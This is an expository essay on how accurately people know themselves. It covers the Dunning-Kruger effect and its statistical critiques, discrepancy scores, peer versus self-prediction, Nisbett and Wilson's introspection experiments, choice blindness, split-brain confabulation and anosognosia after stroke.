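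People tend to think they are above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. Moore and Small (2007) argue that this happens because people know less about others' performance than about their own. Suppose everyone in a class gets 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz and 2 out of 10 on a hard one. A student who knows only her own scores guesses that her classmates got about 7 on the easy quiz and 4 on the hard one, so she concludes that she did better than most on the first and worse than most on the second. Her mistake is about her classmates' scores, and Moore and Small report that accurate information about others makes this kind of mistake smaller.

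### From single answers to an overall rating

One obvious way to judge how well you did on a test is to add up how sure you felt about each answer. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, studied this with 29 people online. In each block of 24 trials, participants alternated between two dot-counting tasks. Each task was either easy (85% correct on average) or hard (67%), and participants either got feedback after each answer or got none. At the end of the block, they chose which task should determine a cash bonus, so they had a financial reason to pick the one they had done better on.

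When neither task gave feedback, people chose the easier one about 64% of the time, so they had some sense of how they had done. But when only the hard task gave feedback, they chose that one about 64% of the time, even though they had done worse on it. Feedback changed how good they thought they were without changing their accuracy. In a second experiment with blocks of different lengths, longer practice helped people tell the easy task from the hard one when both gave feedback, but not when neither did.

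Rouault and colleagues think it less likely that people simply preferred to bet on a task where they knew their score. People also gave lower ratings to the tasks without feedback, and the ratings involved no bet. Adding up their confidence in each answer could produce the same result. Someone who gets 17 of 20 answers right but feels only 70% sure of each would estimate a score of 14.

Accurate feedback can also mislead people about how well they are doing. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 230 and 278 people. Participants played games that involved judging berries and remembering fruit, and an "auditor" occasionally appeared and correctly told them whether their last answer was right. In some blocks he appeared mostly after correct answers, and in others mostly after errors.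 People's estimates of their overall performance were much higher in the first kind of block than in the second, although their accuracy was the same.

The overall estimates also rose and fell with people's average confidence. Once Katyal and colleagues controlled for confidence, accuracy no longer predicted the estimates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the games adjusted their difficulty to keep everyone near 71% correct, so accuracy varied too little to predict much.

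People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression responded normally to the auditor, but their overall estimates rose less than other people's after moments of high confidence. This could explain how someone can perform well for years without coming to believe it. Fleming suggests treating the overall estimate as a starting assumption that people rely on when they are new to a task and revise with experience. He adds that researchers know little about how people revise it over longer periods.

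### Are the least skilled also the least aware?

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning published a study of students who took tests of humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the others on average, but estimated that they had done better than about 62%. Those in the top quarter placed themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that poor performers also have trouble recognising how badly they do, because a person needs the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one.

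The statistical objection is that much of this pattern would appear even if everyone had equally limited insight. Take a correlation of 0.3 between test and self-rating. The bottom quarter averages about the 12th percentile by definition, and on a bell curve its average score is 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. The average self-rating of the same people will be only

$$0.3 \times 1.27 = 0.38$$

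standard deviations below the mean, which is the 35th percentile of self-ratings. (Averaging their individual percentiles gives about the 39th.) By the same calculation, the top quarter averages the 88th percentile on the test but rates itself near the 65th. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens whenever two measures correlate imperfectly.

The 35th percentile is still far from the 62nd. Suppose that everyone, skilled or not, also rates themselves 0.7 standard deviations too high, as people might on a test that feels easy. Suppose that everyone rates themselves too low by the same amount on a test that feels hard.

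| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average position on the test | 12th | 88th |
| Self-rating with a correlation of 0.3 | 35th | 65th |
| The same, if everyone rates themselves too high | 62nd | 86th |
| The same, if everyone rates themselves too low | 14th | 38th |

In every row, self-ratings follow ability equally well for skilled and unskilled people. Yet the unskilled appear to have much less insight into their ability than the skilled in the third row, and much more in the last.

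Some critics go further and call the whole effect an illusion. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a blog post, shows that the pattern appears even in random numbers. The overestimates are therefore not evidence that poor performers have *less* insight than everyone else. They are still real overestimates, because if self-ratings are random, nobody has any insight, and people in the bottom quarter do overrate themselves.

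Errors in the test could exaggerate the pattern too. If the same test both sorts people into quarters and supplies the score for comparison, some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck, and their self-ratings look too high when they were about right. According to an article in The Psychologist defending the effect, critics charge that studies "double-dip" in this way. Researchers can avoid the problem by sorting people with one set of questions and scoring them with another. But test error can't be the main reason for the weak correlation. In the ten meta-analyses where Zell and Krizan could compare corrected and uncorrected correlations, correcting for measurement error raised the average only from 0.27 to 0.35. In the example, that would move the bottom quarter's self-rating from the 37th percentile to the 33rd.

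A better test of Kruger and Dunning's claim is whether self-ratings become less informative as ability falls. If they do, the ratings should scatter more widely among low scorers or rise less steeply with ability at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for both patterns in a general community sample and found that people misjudged their intelligence by about the same amount at every level of ability.

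Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result probably comes from how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted participants' ratings of their intelligence relative to other people's into IQ scores. They spaced the ratings evenly along the IQ scale, but IQ scores are bunched in the middle, so moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 4 IQ points, while moving from the 85th to the 95th takes about 9. Even spacing therefore changes which errors look large, and the result depended on the errors being equal in size.

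The best evidence that less skilled people are also worse at judging their own answers comes from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021). Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the original studies, on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 people in each. They then compared two models of how a sensible person estimates her score. In both, she combines the score she expected with her impression of how the test went. If she expected 14 out of 20, has the impression that she got 6, and weights them equally, she will say 10. That alone makes low scorers overestimate and high scorers underestimate. A model in which the ability to tell whether an answer is correct depends on skill fitted the data better than one in which everyone is equally good at it.

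So low performers do seem to be worse at spotting their own errors in grammar and logic. The conflict with Gignac and Zajenkowski is less direct than it may seem, because estimating your score on a test you have just taken is different from rating your intelligence. The result also doesn't show that low performers have an additional defect of self-monitoring, because trial-by-trial confidence studies show that even an ideal rater is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones when she barely grasps the task. Kruger and Dunning's double burden may be nothing more than this effect. A person who is bad at grammar would still be a poor judge of her own grammar, but the original graph greatly exaggerates how much worse a judge she is than other people.

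### What a discrepancy score measures

The same problems affect discrepancy scores, which many researchers use to measure awareness. A discrepancy score is the self-rating minus the test result, or minus an informant's rating. Call the self-rating *S* and the test score *T*, and put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate at *r*, then

$$\text{corr}(S - T,\; T) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}.$$

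With *r* = 0.3, this is −0.59. People with low test scores will have high discrepancy scores even if nobody differs in insight, because the test score is part of the discrepancy score.

Anything that predicts ability will therefore seem to predict awareness. Suppose that years of education correlate at 0.5 with the test and at 0.15 with self-ratings, as we would expect if education affected self-ratings only through ability. Education will then correlate at −0.30 with the discrepancy score. A researcher could easily report that education improves self-awareness when it has only improved test scores.

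Limits on the scale contribute to the same pattern. As the blog Replication Index notes, a student who gets everything right can't overestimate her score. If everyone recognises all their correct answers but overlooks 80% of their errors, then on a 20-question test someone with 4 errors will overestimate their score by about 3 points and someone with 14 errors by about 11, though the two are equally bad at noticing mistakes.

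If people estimate how many questions they got right, researchers can subtract the actual number to find the error. But a rating of 7 out of 10 for "memory" and a score of 31 on a word list have no common unit. Researchers usually express each as a distance from the group average. This makes the group's average discrepancy zero whatever the truth is, so the method can't detect overrating shared by the whole group.

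Discrepancy scores still describe how wrong a person is, if the units match and the test is a good one. But the size of the error is not a good measure of the person's capacity for insight. A better way to study that capacity is to check whether a person's self-rating is higher than the self-ratings of other people with the same test score. This removes most of the built-in link with ability, though some of it will remain if the test is unreliable.

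### What other people know better

Other people may rate a person more accurately than that person does, but Simine Vazire, a psychologist who studies self-knowledge, argues that this depends on the trait. Her *self-other knowledge asymmetry* model is based on how easily other people can observe a trait and how much it matters to people to have or lack it. Anxiety is largely hidden, so the person who has it has more to go on than an observer does. Being intelligent matters a great deal to most people, and Vazire expects this to distort their view of themselves more than their friends' view of them.

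Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, tested the model with 165 people. Participants rated their own personalities, and each was also rated by four friends and up to four strangers who had just met them. The participants then took a series of behavioural tests, which supplied the outside measure. Participants were the best judges of their own anxiety-related traits, and friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. For traits anyone can see, such as talkativeness, participants, friends and strangers were about equally good judges.

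In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that close friends and relatives often rated people's intellect more positively than those people rated their own. But they rated the cleverest people highest, while some participants overrated themselves, others underrated themselves, and these self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Flattery therefore doesn't explain the results, because the friends' ratings had a larger positive bias but were better at telling people apart. A researcher who looked only at the average error would have wrongly concluded that the self-ratings were more accurate.

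"Almost no relationship" is probably too pessimistic as a general rule. A correlation from 165 people can easily be off by 0.15 in either direction, and the correlation in the much larger meta-analysis of intelligence is 0.30. Friends' ratings may still be more accurate than self-ratings, but the gap is likely to be smaller than Vazire's data suggest.

Which other person we ask also matters. In replies published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire says that strangers, and even friends, have difficulty detecting traits like intelligence and insecurity, and that people very close to us are probably the best judges. But relatives' ratings did poorly among Harvey and Pinkham's patients, so closeness does not guarantee accuracy.

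Other people have often judged a person's everyday behaviour as accurately as that person did, or more so. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances' judgements predicted behaviour in the laboratory better than self-judgements in nearly every comparison, including how assertive and how talkative people were. In a later report on her research, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. This is an average across traits, so a person may still know far more than her friends do about her own worries, and rather less about how clever she is.

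### When peers predict better

Predictions make the comparison simpler because the outcome is eventually known. An article in The Psychologist describes a study in which people predicted what they would do in an upcoming election. Their predictions correlated at 0.51 with what they did. Predictions by strangers who knew five facts about each person's view of the election correlated at 0.48.

*Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* (Helzer and Dunning, 2012) reports three studies, including one in which students predicted their next exam score and one that used a laboratory task. A peer also made the same prediction about each participant. Self-predictions and peer predictions correlated equally well with the results, but the peers were less optimistic and so came closer to the actual scores. People predicting their own performance gave more weight to the score they were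 aiming for, while the peers gave more weight to past achievement.

Participants did not apply this reasoning consistently. They considered past behaviour the better guide when predicting someone else, but thought that someone predicting *them* would do better to know their aims. Feedback may not correct this kind of optimism. *Unskilled and optimistic* found overconfident predictions "despite calibrated knowledge of relative skill", as its full title puts it.

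If self-predictions correlate with results as well as peer predictions do, peers are more accurate because they are less biased. A teacher who knows from past exams how much her students usually overestimate their scores can subtract that amount from a student's prediction, and on average the corrected prediction will be as accurate as a peer's. The student could make the same correction herself, but only if she is willing to treat her own past results as she would somebody else's.

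## Experiments on people's reasons for what they did

Researchers test people's stated reasons for an action by varying a possible cause and seeing whether people mention it, because stated reasons can't be checked against a later outcome the way predictions can.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected experiments of this kind and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

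### Cords, detergents and stockings

Their oldest example is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects such as poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. Most people could not think of the hardest one, which was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. People then tied on a weight and made a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds.

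When Maier asked people how they had got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before moving the cord, Maier had also given some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part. So even the people who named the right cause may not have noticed its effect, and may have just picked the most likely cause they could remember.

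Nisbett and Wilson's own studies used more ordinary tasks. In one, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to bring another word to mind later. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when naming a detergent. All eight such pairs made their target words more common, raising the average frequency from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

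These explanations are weaker evidence of poor insight than they seem. If 10% of people would have said "Tide" anyway, the word pair made the difference for only about half of the students who said it. The others may well have thought of Tide because their mothers used it, and nobody can tell which students those were. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who said so was a poor guide to the number affected, ranging from 0% to 244% of the estimated number depending on the target word.

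In a study disguised as a consumer survey, 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everybody said no, usually with a worried glance. (Nisbett and Wilson discovered this effect by accident, after failing to influence people's judgements of clothing with smells.)

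The stockings were identical, so no pair could have been chosen for a better knit or sheerness. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also suggest that shoppers might look along the row from left to right and put off choosing until they near the end. If so, a shopper who says the last pair seemed best may be describing her impression correctly and be wrong only about its cause.

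People also named causes that had made no difference. In another study, students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in general. They weren't very good at finding such situations, though, since by their own account their predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

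### What the observers knew

Because these errors don't show how people arrive at their explanations, Nisbett and Wilson asked observers to read a description of an experiment and guess what would influence the people in it. The observers had no access to the participants' minds, so if they named the same causes as the participants did, the participants could also have given their answers without access to their own minds.

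In the word-pair study, observers' guesses about which pairs would affect which answers correlated positively with participants' reports. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson cite a similar finding by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other people are present. Participants denied this influence however the researchers asked, and observers who read about the experiments agreed with them. Nisbett and Wilson report no observer comparison for the cords or the stockings.

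Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the fullest comparison. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent the applicant seemed, then said how much each detail had influenced each rating.

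By comparing readers who had seen a detail with readers who had not, the researchers could estimate its average effect. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her. The correlations were as follows:

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
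| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, and observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson infer that the readers had not observed what influenced them and had relied, like the observers, on shared theories about what influences people. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but few know that they tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her.

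On this view, a correct explanation isn't evidence of introspection either. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties and checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a person should count as aware of an influence only if her report is more accurate than that of an observer who knows the general situation. Researchers now make similar comparisons to test whether language models know anything about themselves that an outside observer doesn't.

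### Averages and individuals

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they considered clear evidence that readers had access to their mental processes.

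Averages can hide such access. In an invented example, spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant 2 points more and has no effect on the rest, and every reader reports this correctly about herself. The average report and the average effect are both 1 point. An observer who guesses 1 point for everyone will look as accurate on average as the readers, although only the readers know whether the coffee affected them.

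Smith and Miller also thought the test was unfair to the participants. The experimenters knew what effect a detail had because they had compared two groups. Each participant saw only one version of the file, so she could not make that comparison.

Nisbett and Bellows's correlations are also very imprecise, because each one compares only five details. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.14 across five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Five points are therefore too few to support Nisbett and Wilson's claim that the readers' accuracy on three of the ratings was "literally nil".

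The psychologist Peter White, who wrote several papers on the dispute in the 1980s, questioned whether the accuracy of a causal explanation is a good test of awareness. He objected that being wrong about a cause doesn't show that a person was unaware of her thoughts. A woman may be fully aware of noticing the coffee stain and feeling sorry for the applicant, yet misjudge how much this changed her rating. She may also name the right cause without having been aware of anything, which Nisbett and Wilson would accept.

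*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data could reflect *demand characteristics*, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter wants. It says that comparing participants with observers cannot separate this explanation from Nisbett and Wilson's. If an interviewer apologises for a noise and then asks whether it affected a participant's opinion of a film, the question suggests an answer, and an observer who reads about the situation can pick up the same suggestion. The two may therefore agree because they are responding to the same question, regardless of what the participant knows about her own mind.

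The criticisms weaken the general conclusion more than the individual findings. Almost nobody recognised the effect of the stockings' position, and reanalysing the job application experiment does not change that. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

### Reporting a thought and explaining it

Another reply is that many of the errors are real but result from the questions people were asked. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can reliably report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment. People can say this information aloud while they work (a concurrent report) or answer questions afterwards from memory (a retrospective report). If a question is about something they never attended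 to, they have no memory of it, so they infer an answer.

Some concurrent reports also take more work than others. Someone doing a sum in her head can say aloud the words she is already using, while someone thinking in pictures has to put them into words first. Someone who must also explain her motives as she goes has to produce information she might not otherwise have thought about, which can change the thinking the researcher wanted to study.

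Ericsson and Simon trusted specific answers more than general ones. If people who have solved a problem agree that they broke it into smaller goals, they may only be saying what sounds sensible. But if someone immediately names a particular goal that suits the problem and fits other evidence of how she solved it, she probably remembers it. Experimenters often wait until people have done dozens of rounds, then ask how they did the tasks in general. By then people remember little about any one round, and they may have begun to do the task automatically.

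In Maier's experiment, though, thinking aloud would not have shown what prompted the professor's idea. He may really have imagined monkeys, and he could have said so as it happened. But he couldn't have reported that the moving cord prompted the image unless he had noticed the connection. Thinking aloud can give the order of someone's thoughts without showing why one followed another.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Delay alone can't explain Nisbett and Wilson's results, since they often asked people within seconds. But they acknowledge their studies don't show that people could *never* be accurate. To find out, they suggest interrupting people during a process or telling them beforehand to pay careful attention to it.

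### Reasons for choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to study individuals' explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

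Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including swaps that they said in later interviews they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. People did not detect swaps more often when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Before revealing the trick, they described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing and asked whether they would have spotted a swap, and 84% said yes.

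Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged the ones that did to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people cited a feature that only the new photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Others cited a feature that only the original had, such as a smile when the woman in the new photograph was solemn, so they still remembered something of the original choice. Many reasons, such as a nice face, would fit either photograph.

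*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the wording of the two sets of explanations, using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences. The effect extends beyond faces. In an experiment described by Hall (2010), people chose between two tastes or smells, then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly swapped it for the other. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

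People give similar explanations for photographs they chose and photographs that were swapped in. This suggests that they produce both kinds of explanation in much the same way, but it doesn't show how often the ordinary ones are false. A woman holding the photograph she chose may also work out her reasons by looking at it, and she will often be right, because the features she sees are the ones that attracted her. The same method fails when somebody has changed the photograph. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful explanations are what need arguing for, but their results don't go that far.

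### When the experimenter knows the missing fact

In the photograph experiment, nobody knows why a participant chose the first face. The best-known case in which experimenters knew the cause of a choice comes from "split-brain" patients. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half of the brain, and one flashed to the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech in most people.

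In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right to a patient known as P.S., then asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand, which the right half of the brain mainly controls, pointed to a shovel, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

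The experimenters knew that the snow scene explained the shovel, and that this information had not reached the half of the brain that controlled the patient's speech. He could see his hand pointing to a shovel, so he explained it using the claw, which he could report seeing, instead of saying that he had no idea. Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, which produces explanations for a person's own behaviour. Some patients who deny that they are paralysed give similar explanations for not moving.

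P.S.'s case shows that someone can lack a crucial fact without feeling that anything is missing. But the operation had cut the route by which the fact would normally have reached speech, so we can't infer from his case how often this happens in people with intact brains.

### Reported weights and fitted weights

A researcher needs to see each person make many choices to test whether people know what influenced them individually, rather than what influences people on average. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

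The outside measure was a set of weights that the researchers estimated from the choices. In the standard model, the value of an option is

$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9,$$

where each *x* is how the option scores on an attribute and each *w* is how much the person cares about that attribute. Take just two attributes. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen values A at 0.72 and B at 0.41, so she should choose A. With the weights reversed, the values are 0.33 and 0.74, and she should choose B. After 100 such choices, a computer can find the weights that best account for what she did.

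The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving every attribute considered the same weight, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants followed the standard model. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Between 35% and 47% of participants also identified exactly which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, compared with 17% expected by chance.

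Nisbett and Wilson's test requires people to do better than observers. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. This test is harder than the 1977 one, in which observers knew only the general situation.

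The result also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the task with homes to 147 people working in decision science, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Senior faculty members predicted 0.32. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three people.

Still, participants may not have observed their own decisions. A woman who already knows that she hates small homes could report a high weight on size without remembering anything about how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the reports' accuracy, partly because observers with a similar demographic background to the participant did no better than other observers. This is weak evidence, because two people of the same age, race and gender can want very different homes. A better control, which Nisbett and Wilson proposed in 1977, is to ask people how much weight they give each feature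 before they start choosing. If those answers were just as accurate, the later reports would show that people know their preferences, but not that they noticed how they made each decision.

The observers had enough information to recover the weights, since the computer recovered them from the same choices, but they could not work them out from 100 tables. So participants knew more than another person could tell from their behaviour, but not necessarily more than a good statistical analysis could.

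The experiment's conditions also favoured accurate introspection. All the attributes were visible and labelled, and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Even so, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about people's tendency to introspect didn't predict who would be accurate. Some of that variation is probably noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes.

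### Which questions to ask

People seem to report more accurately than an observer what they consciously compared and how much they cared about it. A woman choosing a flat can usually say that she gave up a larger kitchen for a quieter street. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know more than observers about what they were attending to, what they intended and any unusual reactions they have had before. They describe this as knowledge of the *content* of one's mind rather than its processes. The distinction may not matter much to someone who just wants to know why a tenant chose a flat, because the content often includes the answer.

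People have no such advantage in judging whether something they never treated as a reason changed what they did. Examples include the order of the options, a word learned a few minutes earlier and the presence of other bystanders. Asking the woman whether she would have chosen a different flat if she had seen them in another order mostly reveals what she believes about people and flats.

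## Patients who deny paralysis or blindness after brain damage

A patient's report about whether she can move her left arm is much easier to check than her reasons for choosing a flat, because anyone can see whether she lifts the arm when asked. Yet some patients with *hemiplegia*, paralysis of one side of the body, wrongly say that they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. Some, when asked to clap, insist that they have clapped although only one hand moved.

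The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word *anosognosia* in 1914 for two patients who seemed not to know that a stroke in the right half of the brain had paralysed the left side of their body. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, report that Babinski considered whether such patients were pretending and decided that they were not. He left out anyone with dementia, so a general loss of intellect could not explain the denials. He also asked whether the condition comes only from damage to the right side of the brain, and whether the patients lack the knowledge or are somehow refusing it. Researchers still argue about both questions.

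About 2,000 years ago, the Roman philosopher Seneca described a woman who had suddenly gone blind but didn't know it. She kept asking her keeper to take her out, saying the house was dark. In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who were unaware of blindness caused by brain damage, a condition now called Anton's syndrome. Doctors have since extended Babinski's term "anosognosia" to cover unawareness of memory loss in dementia and of illness in psychosis.

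The blind woman Seneca described had noticed that something was wrong, but she thought the house was dark. Paralysed patients often similarly blame a sprain, a fracture or a recent cold. Langer and Bogousslavsky note that patients' explanations may become more elaborate when a doctor challenges them.

### Asking about the arm

In 1986 the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published a short interview that researchers still use. The examiner starts with a general question and moves to more specific steps until the patient acknowledges the paralysis or no steps remain.

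| Score | When the patient acknowledges the paralysis |
|---|---|
| 0 | After a general question about her health |
| 1 | Only after a specific question about the strength of her limbs |
| 2 | Only after an examination has shown that she can't move them |
| 3 | Never |

A score of 1 is hard to interpret. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) points out that a patient who knows she is paralysed may first mention her pain because it bothers her more. Answers also fluctuate, and a patient may describe her arm correctly, then deny the paralysis moments later.

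In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010) followed 58 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and significant weakness of the left arm. They found anosognosia in 32% of patients within three days of the stroke, 18% about a week later and 5% after six months. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who are interviewed repeatedly can learn the expected answers. A patient who says that her arm is paralysed scores 0 (no anosognosia) whether or not she believes it, so some of the fall may not reflect greater awareness.

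Other studies give very different figures. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, cite rates from 13% to 58% among patients with right-hemisphere damage. Timing explains part of this range, since studies done in the first days find more cases than those done in rehabilitation clinics. The cut-off also matters, and the rates run from about 10% to 32% when researchers don't count patients who score 1. Studies also exclude different patients. Vocat and colleagues excluded those who were too confused or agitated to test, so their percentages don't describe everyone who arrives at a hospital with a stroke.

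Exclusions are a bigger problem after damage to the left half of the brain, because many of these patients have trouble with language and can't answer an interview. Gianna Cocchini and colleagues studied 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. They could interview only 20, of whom two (10%) were unaware of their paralysis. They also used a test in which patients rated the difficulty of everyday actions, shown in drawings, on a visual scale. Thirty patients could be tested this way, and 12 of them (40%) overrated their abilities enough to count as unaware.

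The two percentages don't show whether the drawings are more sensitive than the interview, as researchers often infer. If the 20 patients who could manage the interview were also among the 30 who did the drawings, the extra ten unaware patients could all be people whom the interview had left out. The drawings' discrepancy score also depends on a caregiver's rating, so a caregiver's mistake can make a patient look unaware. The results still make it doubtful that anosognosia is a purely right-hemisphere condition.

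### Unaware of one deficit and not another

Many of these patients are wrong about only some of their deficits, so they have not lost the general ability to judge themselves.

Right-hemisphere strokes often cause *spatial neglect*, a tendency to ignore the left side of space. A patient with neglect may leave out the left half of a drawing or misread the beginnings of words. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, collected studies that had tested awareness of both paralysis and neglect or a similar visual problem in the same groups of right-hemisphere patients. Three of them gave these counts:

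| Study | Unaware of paralysis or weakness | Unaware of another deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Bisiach and colleagues, 1986 | 12 of 36 | 28 of 32 (lost or neglected vision on one side) |
| Berti and colleagues, 1996 | 9 of 34 | 8 of 17 (neglect in drawing), 6 of 10 (neglect in reading) |
| Marcel and colleagues, 2004 | 12 of 42 | 8 of 16 (neglect) |

Gainotti suggests that the right hemisphere works more automatically and less consciously than the left because it lacks language, so patients are less likely to notice when its automatic functions fail. A simpler explanation is that patients may judge themselves equally well whether they are paralysed or overlook things on their left, but have much less evidence in the second case. A paralysed arm keeps getting in the way, whereas a page looks complete to somebody who overlooks its left side, just as nobody sees a dark patch behind their own head.

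That explanation predicts that patients who have noticed their neglect will also have noticed their paralysis. In a study of 57 patients with recent right-hemisphere strokes, Jehkonen and colleagues (2000) found ten who were unaware of their neglect but aware of their weakness, as expected, and two who were aware of their neglect but unaware of their weakness. This pattern, which neurologists call a *double dissociation*, suggests that awareness of each deficit can fail separately. But only two patients contradicted the prediction, and since answers can change within minutes, both could have been examined at a bad moment.

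Patients who are wrong about their paralysis may still report accurately on other abilities, such as memory. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 paralysed stroke patients and reported that the patients did not generally overestimate their other abilities, such as short-term memory. Vocat and colleagues found that unawareness of paralysis was unrelated to unawareness of neglect or to how well patients predicted their performance on tasks that didn't involve movement.

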